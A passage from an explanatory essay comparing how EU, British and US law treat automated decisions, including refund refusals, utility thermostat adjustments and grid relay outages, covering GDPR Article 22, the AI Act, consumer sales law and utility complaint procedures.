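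### Article 22 and decisions without people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to companies and public bodies of every kind. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one without meaningful human involvement, if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

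The boot buyer would have to meet several conditions to use these rights. The shop used her personal data when it looked up her order, and no employee took part in the refusal. But losing $80 is probably not significant enough for most people, though it might be for someone very poor. Her case would be stronger if a fraud score led the shop to close her account and bar her from buying again.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the article broadly. In the *SCHUFA* case, decided in December 2023, a German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from a credit agency. The agency argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't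 have been required to. The same reasoning could apply to a company that supplies fraud scores to a shop, if the shop follows them almost automatically.

The second leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation and use it to challenge the decision. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to the court or the data protection authority, which would weigh her rights against the company's.

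The Court suggested that a company might satisfy this duty by explaining how different data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote's doubts about such explanations apply here. A woman who learned that a higher income would have got her the phone contract still couldn't tell whether the agency had recorded her income correctly. She would also need to request her data, which the GDPR allows.

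Companies can't escape Article 22 by having an employee approve every automated decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their involvement was more than symbolic. Research on automation bias suggests that courts are right to look at what the reviewer did, because someone with the authority to disagree can still approve almost everything.

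A company normally has a month to respond to a request under these articles, and the person can complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation. The GDPR doesn't specify who should hear the objection or what standard the reviewer should apply, so the reviewer can be a colleague of whoever designed the system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision.

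### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles took effect in February 2026. A company can now generally fully automate a significant decision on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, provided that it has safeguards. Only decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records, still require a contract, a law or consent to justify them.

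The safeguards resemble the European ones. The company must tell people about such decisions and let them put their case, have a person intervene and contest the outcome. Someone who already knows her rights may notice little difference. The change affects people who never object, because the law now allows more companies to let a machine decide first and involve a person only on request. Since June 2026, organisations have also had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days and respond without undue delay, which gives people a formal way to start a challenge.

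None of this helps the residents in the blackout, in Britain or the EU, because data protection law covers decisions about identifiable people. The relay cut off a circuit of 4,000 homes based on the grid's frequency and processed no data about any resident. The thermostat scheme is different because the utility picked individual homes from its customer records. Three degrees of extra warmth would hardly be significant for most families, but it could be for a grandmother with a heart condition. Her household could then demand that an employee review the adjustment, although the reply might arrive weeks after the hot afternoon.

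### The AI Act and the exception for critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity but not ordinary refund chatbots. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A regulator could ask whether a dispatcher too busy to examine an assistant's plan meets that standard.

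Article 86 gives people affected by some high-risk AI systems a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the article excludes critical infrastructure, which includes electricity supply, so if an operator cut off a resident's power on an AI system's advice, she would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

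The Act makes two related exceptions for organisations that use high-risk AI in critical infrastructure. They don't have to assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand, as public bodies and some companies must for other uses, and they register it with national authorities instead of in the EU's largely public database. There are sensible reasons for this secrecy, since detailed information about a grid's defences could help an attacker and most decisions about a grid aren't about one person. Still, a utility could describe the role AI played in a power cut a month afterwards without revealing the grid's weak points. Residents can at least complain to the authority that enforces the Act, but it doesn't have to give them the explanation they can't get under Article 86.

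Most of these duties don't yet apply. The Act was to apply them from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone those for listed high-risk uses, including electricity supply, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it probably has little effect before then either. But since August 2026, suppliers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

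The Act would not cover the relay, whatever the date. Under the legal definition, an AI system must infer how to produce its output, and lawmakers explained that this excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. An engineer's fixed setting of 59.3 hertz is such a rule, and so is the date check on the boots.

### American rights to have a decision reviewed

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states are creating narrower rights. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *ADMT Chatbot Pre Rulemaking Considerations Document* (2026), a new state law on automated decisions requires disclosures and a human review after an adverse outcome. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules on both by 1 January 2027, and the department set a hearing on its draft for 26 October 2026. The attorney general may also define when a system "materially influences"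 a decision. A narrow definition could let companies avoid the law by having an employee give final approval, while a broad one would resemble the European Court's approach in *SCHUFA*.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for companies that use automated systems in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Companies must follow them from 1 January 2027, the day AB 1609 takes effect. People can opt out of automation for many of these decisions unless the company offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. For a refused refund, the state requires only a conversation. This difference is reasonable if it reflects the stakes, since reviewing every refund would cost more. It is harder to justify for electricity, which the rules don't list even though losing it can be dangerous.

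### When sales law decides the refund

The boot buyer may not need these procedural rights if other laws entitle her to a remedy. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets a customer reject faulty goods and get a full refund within 30 days, and that period can't begin before the goods are delivered. Her boots arrived ten days ago, so if the sole was defective, the shop owes her a refund whatever its returns policy says about the order date.

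In the EU, a seller is generally liable for defects that appear within two years of delivery. For at least the first year, the law presumes a defect was there from the start unless the seller proves otherwise. The seller can usually try a repair or replacement first, but must refund the customer if that fails or the seller refuses to do it. American states commonly imply a promise that goods are fit for ordinary use, but the customer has more to argue about, including the remedy and whether the seller validly excluded the promise.

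These laws change what an employee or a good chatbot should tell the customer. A program that applies the shop's policy perfectly can still refuse her unlawfully. But she has to know about the law or find someone who does.

### Disputing a bill or a disconnection

Electricity customers have long had formal procedures for disputing bills, which shops' customers mostly lack. In New York State, a residential customer who disputes a bill first complains to the utility, which must investigate. If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can take the dispute to the Department of Public Service, whose staff obtain the utility's records and reach a decision. She can then ask for an informal hearing or review, and appeal to the Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator. The same procedure applies whether an employee mistyped the meter reading or software estimated it.

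A New York utility can't disconnect a home over a disputed amount while the complaint is pending, as long as the customer pays the part she doesn't dispute. It must also send a final notice at least 15 days before disconnecting. A doctor's certificate of a medical emergency prevents disconnection for 30 days and can be renewed. EU law also forbids suppliers to disconnect customers over a matter that is still the subject of a complaint or an out-of-court dispute.

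This protection may help customers more than a fast connection to an employee. The shop holds the boot buyer's $80 throughout the argument and so gains from every delay, whereas a utility that must keep supplying a home has a reason to answer the complaint. But the protection works only if the billing software has a record of the complaint. If a chatbot logs "I don't owe this" as a general inquiry, a batch of disconnection orders could include a home that the law protects.

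In Britain, a household must first complain to its supplier. It can go to the Energy Ombudsman after eight weeks, or sooner if the supplier declares a deadlock. Eight weeks is tolerable for an overcharge but too long for someone without heating. In 2025, the government proposed cutting the wait to four weeks. The ombudsman can order the supplier to explain its decision, apologise, correct the account and pay up to £10,000. The household can therefore get a reason and a new decision from a reviewer who doesn't work for the supplier.

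An American customer can complain about a thermostat scheme through the same route as for a bill if the scheme is part of the utility's regulated service. The commission's staff could find that an adjustment lasted longer than the utility's terms allow, and order a credit. An individual complaint is unlikely to succeed if the utility followed terms that the commission approved. A family with a medical need would do better to ask for an exception when the commission next reviews the scheme.

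### Disputing an outage

Complaint procedures are weakest when an automatic device cuts power to protect the grid. Nobody can reverse the cut, and customers usually get compensation only after a long interruption. New York requires utilities to credit households and pay for some spoiled food if a widespread outage lasts more than three days. Britain's standard payments start sooner, commonly after 12 hours in normal weather, or after 24 hours for rotating cuts during a shortage. The neighbourhood relay's customers would probably be reconnected too soon to qualify in either place.

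On 9 August 2019, two large generators in Britain failed within moments of a lightning strike, and automatic relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers. Local networks restored power to all of them within about 45 minutes. After an Ofgem investigation, the companies responsible for two generating sites agreed to pay £4.5 million each. A network company paid £1.5 million for reconnecting customers before the system operator had allowed it. The money went to a fund for energy consumers in need. The companies had to answer to a regulator with access to their records, but residents had no hearing where they could ask why their own street had lost power.

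A customer can still write to the utility, complain to the regulator and speak when the regulator considers the load-shedding plan. Going to court is often hopeless, especially where the system operator has immunity, as in Texas.

### New York's reports on utility AI

In September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered the state's utilities to report their use of AI twice a year. Such reports could reveal changes that individual complaints can't. A household that receives a disconnection notice doesn't know whether a model ranked it above its neighbours, and the employee on the phone may not know either. The regulator could see from the reports that several utilities had begun ranking overdue accounts with a model, then ask how they check for medical notes.

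The order creates a duty to the regulator, but it doesn't entitle a household to speak to a person, receive an explanation of its own case or get a new decision. A supplier may also have replaced a model twice in the six months between reports. The most useful entries for customers would identify which decisions a system influences, whether it can act without approval, and how many of its decisions employees later reversed. A list of product names would give the regulator little to investigate.

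### The laws applied to the three decisions

To compare the laws, suppose each of the three opening decisions happened in a place where the law being discussed applies, and that the shop and the utility are private companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Law | Refused refund for the boots | Thermostat raised by three degrees | Neighbourhood cut off by a relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609, from January 2027 | An employee within 15 minutes or an appointment, but no duty to reconsider | The same, though a grid emergency may excuse a delay | A conversation about the outage, though the emergency will probably excuse a delay |
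| New York City's proposed rule | Notice that she is dealing with a machine, and a route to a person or a listed alternative; restitution if the shop breaks the rule | Possibly the same for the utility's chatbot, if the city's powers extend to a state-regulated utility | At most, better access to the service desk |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Nothing, because boots aren't a financial service | Nothing | Nothing |
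| Article 22 of the GDPR | Probably nothing, because the effect is too small | Perhaps human review, if the heat seriously affects someone in the home | Nothing, because the relay uses no personal data |
| Britain's 2025 changes | As in the EU | As in the EU, but the utility needs less justification for automating | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Notice that she is dealing with a chatbot, but no explanation of the refusal | Probably no explanation | Nothing for a fixed relay; oversight but no explanation if a high-risk AI system chose the cut |
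| British and EU sales law | A refund in Britain if the sole was defective; usually repair or replacement first in the EU | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Utility regulator or ombudsman | Doesn't apply; she can try her card issuer or a small claims court | Can correct a breach of the scheme's terms, usually after the event | Can investigate the utility and sometimes order compensation, but can't undo the cut |
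| New York's AI reporting order | Doesn't apply | May tell the regulator that AI picked the homes | Little, because the relay isn't AI |
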